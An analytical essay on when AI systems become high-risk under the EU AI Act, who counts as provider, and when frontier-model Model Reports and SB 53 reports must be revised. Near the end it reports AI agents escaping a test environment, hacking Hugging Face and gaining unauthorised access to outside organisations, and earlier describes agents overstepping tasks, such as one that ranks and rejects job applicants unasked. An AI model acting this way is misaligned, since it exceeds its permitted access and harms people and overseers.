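System A's vendor recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. A change control plan covers the update, so the update alone is probably not a substantial modification. But Systems B and C now receive scores based on a different population from the one their vendors used for validation.

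Suppose the old version of System A would have rated an 80-year-old high-risk and the new version rates her medium-risk. The new score may well be more accurate. Even so, System C will raise the alarm only at worse readings than before, and System D may treat her bed as available sooner. System C's vendor chose thresholds to suit the old scores, so System C can become less safe even though nobody has changed it.

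The FDA's impact assessment would not necessarily catch this either. It covers a change's effects on other software and hardware in the same device, but the guidance does not require it to cover effects on other companies' products that use the device's output. The hospital is in the best position to notice, because it can see the whole chain. Before accepting the update, it could run a few hundred past cases through all four systems and compare the results. To do that, it would need advance notice from System A's vendor and permission to keep the old version while it tests.

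### What could transfer to frontier models

A frontier developer could adopt much of the testing procedure. It could set pass marks before training a new version, compare that version with both the original and the current one, and withhold it if it fails. It could also publish a dated list of versions and changes, much as UpDoc's labelling must describe its updates.

The requirement to stay within the intended use is harder to transfer to frontier AI models. It works for UpDoc because its intended use, giving insulin instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes, is narrow. An intended use of "general assistance" would exclude almost nothing.

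The tests in a device plan also mostly check that the device still does its job well enough. A plan for a frontier model would need upper limits on dangerous abilities too, and a new version that exceeded them would fall outside the plan. Testers would still miss abilities that nobody had thought to measure, as could happen with the intensive care software.

Change control plans are a better fit for products built on frontier models. A company whose product has a narrow purpose can leave the most important decisions to ordinary code, as UpDoc does, and plan tests for a new underlying model. The company would need the model's supplier to offer fixed versions and announce withdrawal dates in advance.

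A frontier developer's voluntary plan would be much weaker than one under section 515C. The FDA reviews a device manufacturer's plan before the device goes on sale, and usually has to agree before the manufacturer can change the plan. A developer with a voluntary plan can lower the pass mark after a model has failed.

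## When does EU law treat a general-purpose system as high-risk, and who is responsible?

Article 6 of the AI Act classifies systems as high-risk largely by their intended purpose. A company that builds a recruitment tool on a frontier model will therefore need a conformity assessment for it, while the developer of a general assistant built on the same model may not. Article 25 sets out when responsibility for a system passes from the company that first sold it to someone else.

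### From purpose to category

A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers products and their safety components when the product falls under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I and needs an independent assessment before sale, as many medical devices do. Article 6(2) covers systems whose intended purpose appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The employment entry includes filtering job applications.

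Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* explains that the provider must assess a system's intended use before release, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. A tool that materially influences a hiring decision may be high-risk even if a human makes the final decision, according to Angene (2026) in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*.

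Article 6(3) exempts some systems that would otherwise be on the list. A provider can conclude that its system poses no significant risk because, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for an assessment. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high risk AI systems* includes some of the Commission's examples, such as classifying documents and reorganising information. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people by automatically processing personal data to evaluate them. Providers decide for themselves whether their systems are exempt, but a national authority can overrule them under Article 80.

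The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III uses and in August 2027 for products. Amendments in force since 27 July 2026 moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the standards bodies had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026.

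Systems already on sale can have even longer to comply. Under the amended Article 111, a system on the market before the relevant date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) A vendor that leaves its recruitment software unchanged could therefore stay outside the rules for years. The developer of a general assistant probably couldn't, because it may replace the underlying model several times a year. On this wording, though, the exemption continues if customers find a new use for a system whose design hasn't changed.

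### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

Annex III is easy to apply to a program that only screens CVs. It is harder to apply to a general assistant, which can do much of what the annex lists, such as marking essays and assessing benefit claims, though its provider may not mention any of these uses.

The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" without limiting its use consistently or excluding high-risk uses (paragraph 12). The Commission will then deem the system's intended purpose to include high-risk uses, particularly where they are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" given what the system can do.

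A provider can't avoid high-risk classification by forbidding a use in its terms of service if its examples or marketing promote that use. The Commission wants providers to describe any limits clearly, concretely and consistently across all their materials.

Suppose a company sells an assistant that can rank job applicants. Its website offers help with "any task at work", and its terms don't mention recruitment. Under paragraph 12, the assistant is high-risk. It is still high-risk if the company adds a ban on ranking applicants to its terms but its website features a retailer that halved its hiring time with the product. Suppose the company then removes the retailer's story and states the ban on its website, in its manual and in its sales presentations, without changing the software. The company then has a good case that the assistant is outside the employment category.

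OpenAI describes dots as agents "built to handle everything", which is close to the kind of presentation the Commission has in mind. OpenAI would have to point to exclusions elsewhere, and the Commission would read them alongside that slogan.

Paragraph 12 seems to conflict with the Act's definitions. Article 3(13) puts foreseeable misuse outside the intended purpose, and the Commission repeats this two paragraphs earlier. Yet in paragraph 12, a use being foreseeable counts towards including it in the intended purpose. The two can be reconciled if a foreseeable high-risk use is misuse when the provider has clearly ruled it out, and part of the intended purpose when the provider of a general-purpose system has left it open.

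A court might not accept that reading. Article 3(12) refers to the use "as specified" in the provider's information, and it is hard to argue that a company specifies a use by failing to mention it. *Brain Products*, the case on brain-recording equipment, doesn't settle the point, because BioSemi had expressly said its product was not for medical use. A company that expressly ruled out recruitment, and advertised accordingly, would pass the Commission's test too.

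The paragraph also affects updates. Suppose a developer gives its assistant a new model that can assess creditworthiness from a year of bank statements, which the old model could not do. Credit scoring of individuals is on the Annex III list. If the developer sells the assistant for every use and excludes none, its intended purpose has arguably grown to include credit scoring, even though the developer has not changed the declaration. This is the closest the high-risk rules come to updating an outdated declaration automatically.

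### Industry's objection and a reply

The Business Software Alliance (BSA) is a trade association for companies that sell software to other businesses. Its *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026) argues that no provider can technically prevent every foreseeable high-risk use of a general system. It says paragraph 12 would therefore turn the Act's intended-purpose test into "a capability test" and erase the distinction between general-purpose and high-risk systems. BSA wants the Commission to delete the sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses. Borak's *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (2026) reports that other business groups also warned that the draft could classify general-purpose AI as high-risk.

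In July, BSA made a more modest request in its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026). It asked for examples of contract terms that would be sufficient, and proposed that a system should not be high-risk if its provider clearly presents it as general-purpose and not specifically designed for high-risk uses.

In *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, abeldantas replies that industry is attacking a straw man. The writer represents a Portuguese technology cooperative on the AI Act Advisory Forum, a body of outside experts that the Commission consults. The reply argues that paragraph 12 treats a capable system as high-risk only if the provider sells it for any use and doesn't genuinely exclude the high-risk ones. Developers can exclude them, abeldantas argues, since they already train their models to refuse requests for help with bombs and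 biological weapons. On this view, a company can comply with the high-risk rules or build a version that blocks those uses, but it should not be able to sell an unrestricted product and avoid the obligations.

Both sides read too much into the paragraph. It requires a provider to state its limits consistently across its materials, but not to block every forbidden request, so BSA is wrong that a provider must prevent every such use to avoid classification. The comparison with weapons is also weak. Refusing to explain bomb-making has little effect on ordinary users, but ranking five CVs is much like ranking five hotels, and a filter strict enough to stop recruiters might also stop a job seeker from asking which of two drafts of her own CV is better.

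BSA has a stronger point about how much capability now matters. If a product is sold without limits, a better model can extend its intended purpose, as the bank statements example shows, and that does look like a capability test. But a provider can avoid this by stating exclusions and keeping its advertising consistent with them. Doing so has a commercial cost, since schools, banks and personnel departments are valuable customers, but the high-risk rules are meant to cover companies that want to advertise to those customers for listed uses.

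BSA's July proposal would go too far in the other direction. Nearly every general assistant is "not specifically designed" for recruitment, so a provider could meet that test by saying so in one sentence and keep selling to recruiters.

The Commission closed the consultation on 23 July, a month later than planned. It had said it would adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, but does not appear to have done so by early December. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

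In practice, the guidelines will matter a good deal to frontier developers, because the Commission wrote paragraph 12 and will also enforce the Act for most systems whose provider developed the underlying model. The 2026 amendments made the Commission's AI Office the only supervisor of these systems, which would include ChatGPT and Gemini, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. A recruitment tool that an independent company builds on somebody else's model will normally come under a national authority instead.

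### When another company becomes the provider

Under Article 25(1), a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, though a contract can allocate the obligations differently
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk
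- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk

Changing the purpose matters most for general assistants, and it explains why the argument about paragraph 12 is partly about who must meet the provider's obligations. If an assistant's provider has consistently excluded recruitment, a customer that turns it into a recruitment tool has changed its purpose and becomes the provider. If the provider has not excluded recruitment, the assistant was high-risk from the start. An employer that uses it to rank applicants is then a deployer using it as intended, and the assistant's original provider needs the conformity assessment.

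BSA would put the responsibility on the customer in every case. It told the Commission that "any use" of a general-purpose system by a downstream company for a high-risk purpose changes the system's intended purpose. It argues that the original provider may be unable to see or control what customers do, which is often true. But customers are also badly placed to assess a model they cannot inspect, and some bought the product because the provider advertised it for that use.

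Under the law, substantial modification applies to a system already assessed as high-risk. Article 3(23) defines it as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the intended purpose for which it was assessed. In the new assessment that follows, EU product guidance allows the provider to reuse tests on anything the change didn't affect.

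Schnurr illustrates this with a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department reconfigures it to also assess existing employees for promotion. It feeds in attendance records and performance reviews, which the vendor never used in training or validation, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Unless the vendor's assessment anticipated these changes, they are likely to count as a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider.

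Smaller changes are harder to classify. In one variant, the retailer adds no data or features but uses the system for every vacancy it advertises. The purpose is still recruitment, and Schnurr regards an expansion within one listed use as ambiguous. A good argument for treating this one as substantial is that the vendor assessed the system for entry-level jobs and nobody has checked how well it ranks accountants. In another variant, the department only changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off, using settings the vendor supplied. The vendor presumably expected customers to use those settings, so the change is probably not substantial as long as the new values stay within the range the vendor tested.

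Retraining the system every year on the latest applications would normally count as maintenance, but each retraining might slightly reduce its accuracy for, say, older applicants. Schnurr suggests that regulators could require a periodic check on whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification, similar to the FDA's practice of comparing each new version with the original.

None of this applies to a general assistant that was never high-risk, because it has had no conformity assessment to compare changes against. Its developer can make it far more capable without triggering Article 3(23). The high-risk rules then apply only if someone changes its purpose or if paragraph 12 brings it within their scope.

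### What the original provider still owes

When another company becomes the provider of a system under Article 25(1), the original provider is no longer the provider of that system. Article 25(2) still requires the original provider to cooperate closely with the new one and give it the information and technical access it needs, especially for the conformity assessment.

The 2026 amendments made this duty more specific. Where relevant, the original provider must tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes, give it targeted access for testing, and supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance. The amendments also made breaches of these duties subject to fines under Article 99(4). For a large company, these fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

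The original provider has no duty to cooperate and hand over documents if it "has clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Read literally, this exemption covers the whole of Article 25(2), including the sentence that releases the original provider from its role, but its closing words suggest that the legislators meant to remove only that duty. A clear exclusion therefore helps to keep the assistant out of the high-risk category and means the developer doesn't have to help a customer who ignores it.

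It is still uncertain how clear the exclusion must be. Schnurr asks where it should appear and whether the provider also needs technical safeguards to support it. It would make sense to use paragraph 12's standard for both purposes. Otherwise, a company could advertise its assistant to recruiters, rely on a line in its terms to refuse them documentation, and leave them to complete an assessment without that documentation.

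A developer that rules out high-risk uses may still have a separate duty under Article 25(4). That provision requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, tool or component for it to agree in writing on the information and assistance needed. It contains no exemption for suppliers that have ruled out high-risk uses. Schnurr raised this problem before the legislators settled the final text, and they left it unresolved. If a developer's terms ban use in recruitment but its model ends up in a recruitment tool anyway, the tool's provider could still ask the developer for a written agreement.

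Article 25(4) exempts publicly available tools and components under an open-source licence from its requirement for a written agreement, but it does not exempt general-purpose models. A firm that downloads a Qwen model and builds a recruitment tool on it therefore seems to need a written agreement with Alibaba. It is unclear whether the licence that comes with the download could count as one, and a standard open-source licence does not oblige the developer to provide assistance.

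The original provider may also never learn that another company has replaced it as the system's provider. Schnurr finds no direct duty on a company that modifies a system to notify the original provider. A developer with thousands of business customers would have to find the new provider's entry in the EU database or wait for a request.

### A recruiting tool, a personnel department and an agent

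Schnurr tests these rules on an imaginary chat assistant that its provider did not place on the market as high-risk.

In the simplest case, a company licenses the assistant and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the assistant a job description and a batch of CVs with a prompt, and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. Filtering job applications is on the Annex III list, so the company has changed the assistant's intended purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it has not retrained or altered the underlying model. If the company had licensed only the model, it would still be the provider, but because it had developed a new system rather than changed the purpose of an existing one.

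The next company gives the assistant to all its employees, including the personnel department. Personnel staff still screen and rank applicants themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs and transcripts, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. Schnurr considers it unclear whether this makes the employer a provider.

A summary of one CV looks like the preparatory work that Article 6(3) exempts. A table comparing five applicants is closer to evaluating them, and could count as profiling, which would rule out the exemption. The table may also influence the outcome more than the recruiter realises. CADE Project's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance* reports that CDT Europe, a civil society group, has raised this risk of relying too heavily on a machine's output.

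But the exemption matters only if somebody has given the assistant a high-risk purpose. An employee who types a question into a chat window has not written a statement of purpose under Article 3(12). It seems more sensible to look for a decision by the employer, such as an instruction to use the assistant to compare all applicants, a shared prompt for doing so, or a connection to the applicant database. Otherwise, one recruiter who used the assistant to compare applicants on their own initiative could oblige the company to carry out a conformity assessment.

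BSA's reading has no such limit, and would burden its members' customers. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers, contrary to the Act's aim of regulating in proportion to risk. Some law firms already advise caution. DLA Piper (2026), for example, notes that a business that uses a system for a high-risk purpose may take on a provider's obligations under Article 25. CDT Europe, which generally wants stricter rules than BSA, has also asked the Commission to specify when this happens. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

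The same problem arises in Schnurr's example of a university where lecturers use the assistant to write exam questions and model answers, then mark the students' work by hand against those answers. The assistant never processes the students' work, but a mistake in a model answer could lower the marks of everyone who answered correctly.

The most difficult case arises when the provider enables the assistant to plan and use outside tools. Suppose a manager asks this agent to "get interviews for the warehouse job moving". The agent opens the recruitment inbox, reads 80 applications, scores them, and invites the best eight applicants to interviews. A program built to do this would be high-risk, but here the manager did not ask for a ranking, the employer never decided to automate recruitment, and the provider never offered a recruitment tool.

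Article 25(1)(c) applies only if somebody changes the system's intended purpose, and it is hard to say who did so here. Schnurr concludes that the provision is not well suited to systems whose effective purpose comes from their own behaviour. The agent's conduct might be foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines to include interaction with other systems. But then no company would need a conformity assessment for it, and the 72 rejected applicants would lack the protections that Annex III is meant to give them.

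Freshfields reports that, under the draft guidelines, the Commission would assess agentic systems as a whole, so a provider could not avoid high-risk classification by dividing a recruitment system among several connected agents. Only genuinely separable components that do procedural or preparatory work could be excluded from that assessment. This approach doesn't settle what happens when a system ends up doing recruitment work although nobody set out to build a recruitment system.

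Paragraph 12 gives the clearest answer available. If the provider sold the agent for any task and excluded nothing, ranking applicants was foreseeable and the provider is responsible. If the provider clearly excluded recruitment, the employer is more likely to be responsible because it gave the agent access to the inbox, though it is doubtful that granting access counts as changing the agent's purpose. In OpenAI's tests, dots sometimes overstepped their tasks, which suggests that cases like this will not be rare. A provider that excludes recruitment could reasonably be expected to make its agent stop and ask before scoring people, because a user who never requested a ranking has no reason to check whether rankings are allowed.

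### Modified models and the one-third threshold

All of these rules concern systems. A company that retrains a general-purpose model can also become the provider of a model, with separate duties. The test for this is in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models. As Schnurr summarises it, a company becomes a provider if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Since that is hard to judge, the Commission gives an indicative threshold of one third of the computation used to train the original model, and a company whose modification uses more than that counts as a provider.

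For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is:

3 × 10^25 ÷ 3 = 10^25 operations

Developers of closed models often don't publish their training computation, so the guidelines have a fallback for companies that don't know the figure and can't estimate it. If the original is a model with systemic risk, the threshold becomes one third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For other general-purpose models, it is one third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22. A company modifying the model in the example would face a threshold one third as high if it had to use the fallback.

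Ordinary further training falls far below either number. By a common approximation, training takes about six operations per parameter per token of text. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on a billion more tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10^20 operations, roughly 17,000 times fewer than 10^25.

A modification that uses little compute can still improve a model a great deal. Suppose the company uses a technique like those that Davidson, Denain and colleagues studied, which uses 1% of the original training compute and has the same effect as increasing that compute fivefold. For the model in the example, 1% is 3 × 10^23 operations, about 3% of the threshold. The modified model could perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and the company that modified it would still not count as its provider. Better tools, better scaffolds and larger token budgets may involve no training,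 so they don't count toward the threshold.

Small modifications can also accumulate. If five companies in succession each add training that uses 20% as much computation as the original, they double the total, though none crosses the threshold alone. Chains this long exist. For example, IBM's Granite has five generations of models descended from it.

The threshold does have advantages. A company can calculate the threshold before starting work, and the many people who adapt models on sites such as Hugging Face are spared duties designed for large developers. Those who cross it need to document only their modification. And a company far below it can still be the provider of a high-risk system, like the firm with the recruiting tool, which did no training.

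Neither test catches every important change. Suppose a company uses 6 × 10^20 operations to train an open-weight model to find and exploit software flaws, then sells the result to security consultants. The training compute is far below the one-third threshold, and Annex III does not list hacking. The Commission could still decide that the model's capabilities have changed significantly, because the threshold is only indicative, but a company that had compared its compute with the threshold would not expect it to.

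## When must a frontier model's documents be rewritten?

A developer that changes its own model remains the provider and may have to revise what it has told regulators and customers. The EU's Code of Practice has separate duties for the technical documentation, required for every general-purpose model, and the Model Report, required only for models with systemic risk. California's SB 53 requires a fresh report when a developer deploys a new or "substantially modified" frontier model.

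### Documentation for regulators and customers

Measure 1.1 of the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires signatories to update a model's documentation to reflect "relevant changes" in the information it contains, including for new versions of the same model, but sets no deadline for these updates. Signatories must also keep earlier versions of the documentation until ten years after they put the model on the market.

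The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) would have counted the ten years from the model's withdrawal from the market. Under the final text, a developer can discard the early records while people are still using the model. This difference probably matters most for open-weight models, because people can keep running a downloaded copy indefinitely.

The duty to rewrite depends on what the developer originally wrote. Suppose hospitals start using a general model to write discharge letters. If the developer declared the model to be for "general assistance", or only listed prohibited uses that did not include medical letters, nothing in the documentation has become false. If it wrote that the model was unsuitable for medical work and then began advertising to hospitals, it would have to revise that statement. This creates a poor incentive, because a vague declaration is less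 likely to need an update than a precise one.

If companies that build on the model ask for additional information they need to understand its capabilities and limitations, the developer must provide it, normally within 14 days. For example, a firm that sells a recruitment tool could ask whether a newly reported ability affects its product. It is less clear whether the developer must send existing customers each revision of the documents without being asked.

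### What undermines the case for acceptable risk

The rules on Model Reports are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. Each report must explain in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. Under Measure 7.6, the developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" that explanation. The measure gives five examples:

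- A condition that the developer named in advance has come about.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially, or will. (Affordances are what a model's surroundings allow it to do, such as browse the web.) The causes could include further training, additional tools or more computing time per task.
- People's use of the model, or its integration into AI systems, has changed materially or will.
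- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- Evaluation methods have improved materially, or something else suggests that the risk assessment was materially inaccurate.

This list is much broader than the American rules for medical devices, because a new use that customers find for an unchanged model can be enough to require an update.

A change in use requires the developer to update its report only if it affects systemic risk. The developer can leave the report alone if millions of people start asking a general model to plan their holidays. But if electricity companies start letting the same model operate their networks, the developer probably has to update the report, because a fault or an attack could now have much worse consequences.

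A Model Report also has to describe how the model "has been used and is expected to be used". This comes closer to an honest record of purpose than most public model cards do, because it covers actual use as well as the developer's expectations. Those expectations will always be incomplete. xAI (2026) writes in its safety framework that it is difficult to anticipate all the ways the public might use its models.

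### Conditions named in advance

Measure 7.2 requires the developer to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its explanation would no longer hold. This list works in the opposite way to a device manufacturer's change control plan, because it sets out events after which the developer must reassess the model.

Claude Fable 5, for example, relies on classifiers to keep it from helping attackers, so it needs conditions for when its documents must be rewritten. An obvious condition would be that someone finds a universal jailbreak. A more precise one would be that the classifiers miss more than 1% of a fixed set of attacks. Running that test would show whether the condition had been met, whereas people could disagree about whether "the safeguards become less effective" had been met.

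The developer writes the conditions itself, so it can make them vague or leave out an awkward one. It gains only a little by doing so, because the other four examples still apply. The conditions are most useful to the AI Office, which can compare them with later events. The public may never see them, because the Code requires developers to publish summaries of their Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and developers can remove sensitive material.

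### Deadlines

The timing depends on what prompted the update. A developer that deliberately changes a model must complete a full risk assessment and the updated report before putting the changed version on the market. In other cases, such as an incident or a discovery by outsiders, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the problem. The Code doesn't specify a number of days.

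It can be hard to tell which deadline applies. OpenAI's dots run on GPT-6 Astra, a model it had already released. Giving that model its own computer and browser changes its affordances, and selling it as a permanent agent changes its use. But OpenAI could argue that it launched a new product without changing the model, in which case the stricter deadline wouldn't apply. That would be an odd result, since the company controls when it launches a product as fully as it controls when it releases a new version of a model.

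Under Measure 7.7, the developer must give the AI Office access to the first report by the time the model goes on the market, and to an updated report within five business days after confirming the update. The developer can deliver a report up to 15 business days late to avoid delaying a release, but only if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer immediately provides an interim report. The interim report must explain why the risks are acceptable and describe any material changes in the wider risk landscape.

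For example, if a developer releases a model on Monday 14 June 2027, it could deliver the full report as late as Monday 5 July, ignoring public holidays. It must still complete the risk assessment before release. But for three weeks, the AI Office might have the developer's argument but not the test results behind it or the description of how the developer expects people to use the model.

### The six-month rule

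For its most capable models, a developer must also give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong. It can skip this update if any of three exceptions applies:

- The model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed since the last report.
- The developer will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk, which the developer judges by comparing it with a reference model.

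The exception for unchanged capabilities doesn't mention use, so a developer can skip the six-monthly update even if customers have moved an unchanged model into much riskier work. The change in use may require an update anyway.

While the Code was being drafted, industry lobbied against six-monthly reporting. It argued that a fixed interval has no connection with risk and that safety engineers would spend their time producing redundant documents. It wanted developers to report when they updated their safety frameworks, and to update Model Reports after major shifts in a model's risk. The final Code partly meets these demands. A developer normally has to assess its framework, the general document on how it manages risk, only every 12 months, and the exceptions remove many of the six-monthly updates that would have contained nothing new.

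The best argument for a fixed interval is that a developer may not notice a major shift unless it has a reason to look. The Code also requires continuous monitoring and lighter tests, but the developer chooses when to run the tests and how thorough both are. A fixed date is easier to enforce. The rule may affect the leading developers less than either side expected, because they replace their best models so often and each new model needs its own report. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Mythos 5 about two months after announcing Mythos Preview.

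### California's "substantially modified" model

SB 53's trigger is simpler because it depends only on what the developer deploys. Each new transparency report must state the intended uses again, so a developer that deploys a substantially modified model must reconsider its declaration, at least formally.

California requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a model has been "substantially modified", a term the section creating the reporting duty does not define. They must review the framework at least once a year and, if they change it materially, publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified models, but don't have to publish how they decide which models qualify.

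One argument for leaving the definition to developers is that a fixed rule, like the EU's one-third threshold, would miss changes that use little compute but have large effects. But this approach works only if developers publish a usable test, and the two leading American companies have not made one easy to find.

OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework for both California and the EU. The May 2026 version has a section on updating Model Reports, but it applies only to models subject to the AI Act. The phrase "substantially modified" doesn't appear in the framework. The framework says that OpenAI may run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risk has materially changed, and that these can show whether a report needs updating. This could also be OpenAI's test for California, but the framework doesn't say so.

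Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. The announcement also proposed a federal law requiring developers to update system cards "if models are substantially modified". The proposal repeats California's phrase without defining it. Anthropic also asked for "flexible, lightweight requirements", so it may see the lack of a definition as an advantage.

OpenAI's criteria for the EU are more detailed, but differ from the Code in several places:

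| Subject | Code of Practice | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Change in capability | Further training, more tools or more computing time | Further training |
| Change in use | Use or integration has changed materially | Use or integration into OpenAI's systems materially increases risk |
| Better evaluation methods | Listed as an example | Not listed |
| Every six months | Provide an updated report, with exceptions | Decide whether to update, with exceptions |
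| Exception for an unchanged model | Capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed | Capabilities have not materially changed |
| Exception for a coming release | The developer will release a more capable model within a month | OpenAI plans to release one within a month |

Some of these differences may be harmless, because OpenAI presents its triggers as examples and a public summary can be shorter than the rule it summarises. The exceptions matter more. OpenAI could skip an update because it planned to release a better model in three weeks, and that release could then be delayed by two months. Under the Code's wording, OpenAI would owe the AI Office an updated report on the old model, but under its own wording it might conclude that no update was needed.

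The word "materially" also matters, because several immaterial improvements could add up to a material one. OpenAI compares the model with its state at the "last update", which would catch the cumulative change if that means the last update of the report, but not if it means that of the model.

### A new ability in an unchanged model

Suppose a developer concludes in its Model Report that a model can't reliably complete a long hacking task. Six months after release, an outside tester gives the model more tokens, and it completes the task every time, as GPT-5.5 did in AISI's tests. The developer has not changed the model, and perhaps nobody has used it in an attack.

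In the EU, the discovery could require an update even if the model could have completed the task all along. Besides changes in capabilities, the Code lists better evaluation methods and any other reason to think that the assessment was materially inaccurate as grounds for an update. The need for an update depends on whether the report's conclusion relied on the mistaken result.

A cautious developer may not need to rewrite much. OpenAI says it treats the results of a one-time attempt to bring out a model's abilities as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling". It had already assumed that GPT-6 Astra might be at the "Critical" level of hacking ability, so AISI's results on Zero Energy were bad news about the model but consistent with that assumption. A developer that had ruled out this level would have had to rewrite the central argument of its report.

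SB 53 does not appear to require a new transparency report in this case, however dangerous the ability is, because the developer has not deployed a new or modified model. The developer could still break California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk if it kept telling customers that the model was harmless. But the ban's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would probably protect the original report.

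The two regimes would treat some common changes as follows, assuming that the developer has signed the Code and the model is covered by both:

| Event | EU Model Report | California transparency report |
|---|---|---|
| Further training makes the model much better at hacking | Update before release | New report if the modification is substantial |
| The developer connects the same model to powerful new tools | Update if this undermines the risk case | Unclear |
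| Customers use the same model to control power plants | Update if this undermines the risk case | No new report |
| A new prompt reveals a dangerous ability | Update if this undermines the risk case | No new report |
| A new prompt makes the model better at Latin | No update | No new report |

The entry on tools is unclear because SB 53 refers to a modified version of the model. A developer could say that tools are part of the product and don't change the model. A regulator could answer that the reported test results no longer describe what customers are getting. The regulator's reading better serves the purpose of the report, but the developer's is closer to the wording of the law.

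Even in the EU, discovering a dangerous capability doesn't necessarily change the public statement of intended use. The developer has to correct its risk assessment and may have to add safeguards. But it can keep recommending the model for coding and complex work in the model card, because the model is still good at both.

### What developers have revised so far

Developers do revise their public documents after release. The tracking website ConductAtlas (2026) found that Anthropic had added a changelog to its system card for Claude Sonnet 5. The changelog lists a change on 10 July 2026 to the section on BrowseComp, a test of web research. The edit concerned an evaluation rather than the model's purpose, but readers can see which section changed and when.

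On 2 September, ConductAtlas also detected edits to OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI had changed two sentences in the GPT-5 card, which hardly anyone would notice without a changelog or a saved copy. The Code requires every updated Model Report to include a version number, the date, and an account of what changed and why. SB 53 has no similar rule for revised transparency reports, but developers can easily do the same.

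OpenAI's appendix on dots is a better example of a developer revising a document because the use has changed. It shows that a developer can update a system card without waiting for a new model.

It is much harder to show that a developer changed a model without updating its document. Mythos Preview, which improved between versions with the same name, is a possible case. If Anthropic made the newer version available in the EU, and the improvement undermined the company's case for acceptable risk, it had to update its Model Report first. Outsiders can't check whether it did, because the full report goes to the AI Office rather than the public. A change to the public system card would not show that the report was updated, since the two are separate documents.

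### The AI Office's first requests

The EU's rules for general-purpose models, which require developers to keep their documents up to date, took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models, those released before the rules took effect, into compliance.

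The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can impose these penalties for breaking the AI Act, but not for breaking the voluntary Code. A signatory that ignores Measure 7.6 would lose its easiest way to show that it complies with the Act, but could still try other ways.

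The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, the legal basis for Model Reports. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, sees the requests as the end of a very cooperative period.

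The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the subjects included protecting models from theft, giving outside evaluators access, and monitoring how people use a model after release. The monitoring question is the most relevant here because a developer that doesn't know how customers use its model can't tell when its report has become outdated. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send another request and then impose a fine.

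The requests came after two widely reported incidents. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office had found the two companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. It also notes that legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents. Under the Code, an incident involving a "similar model" can require an update. An escape during testing could therefore oblige a developer to revise its report on a model already on sale, even if it never releases the model that escaped.

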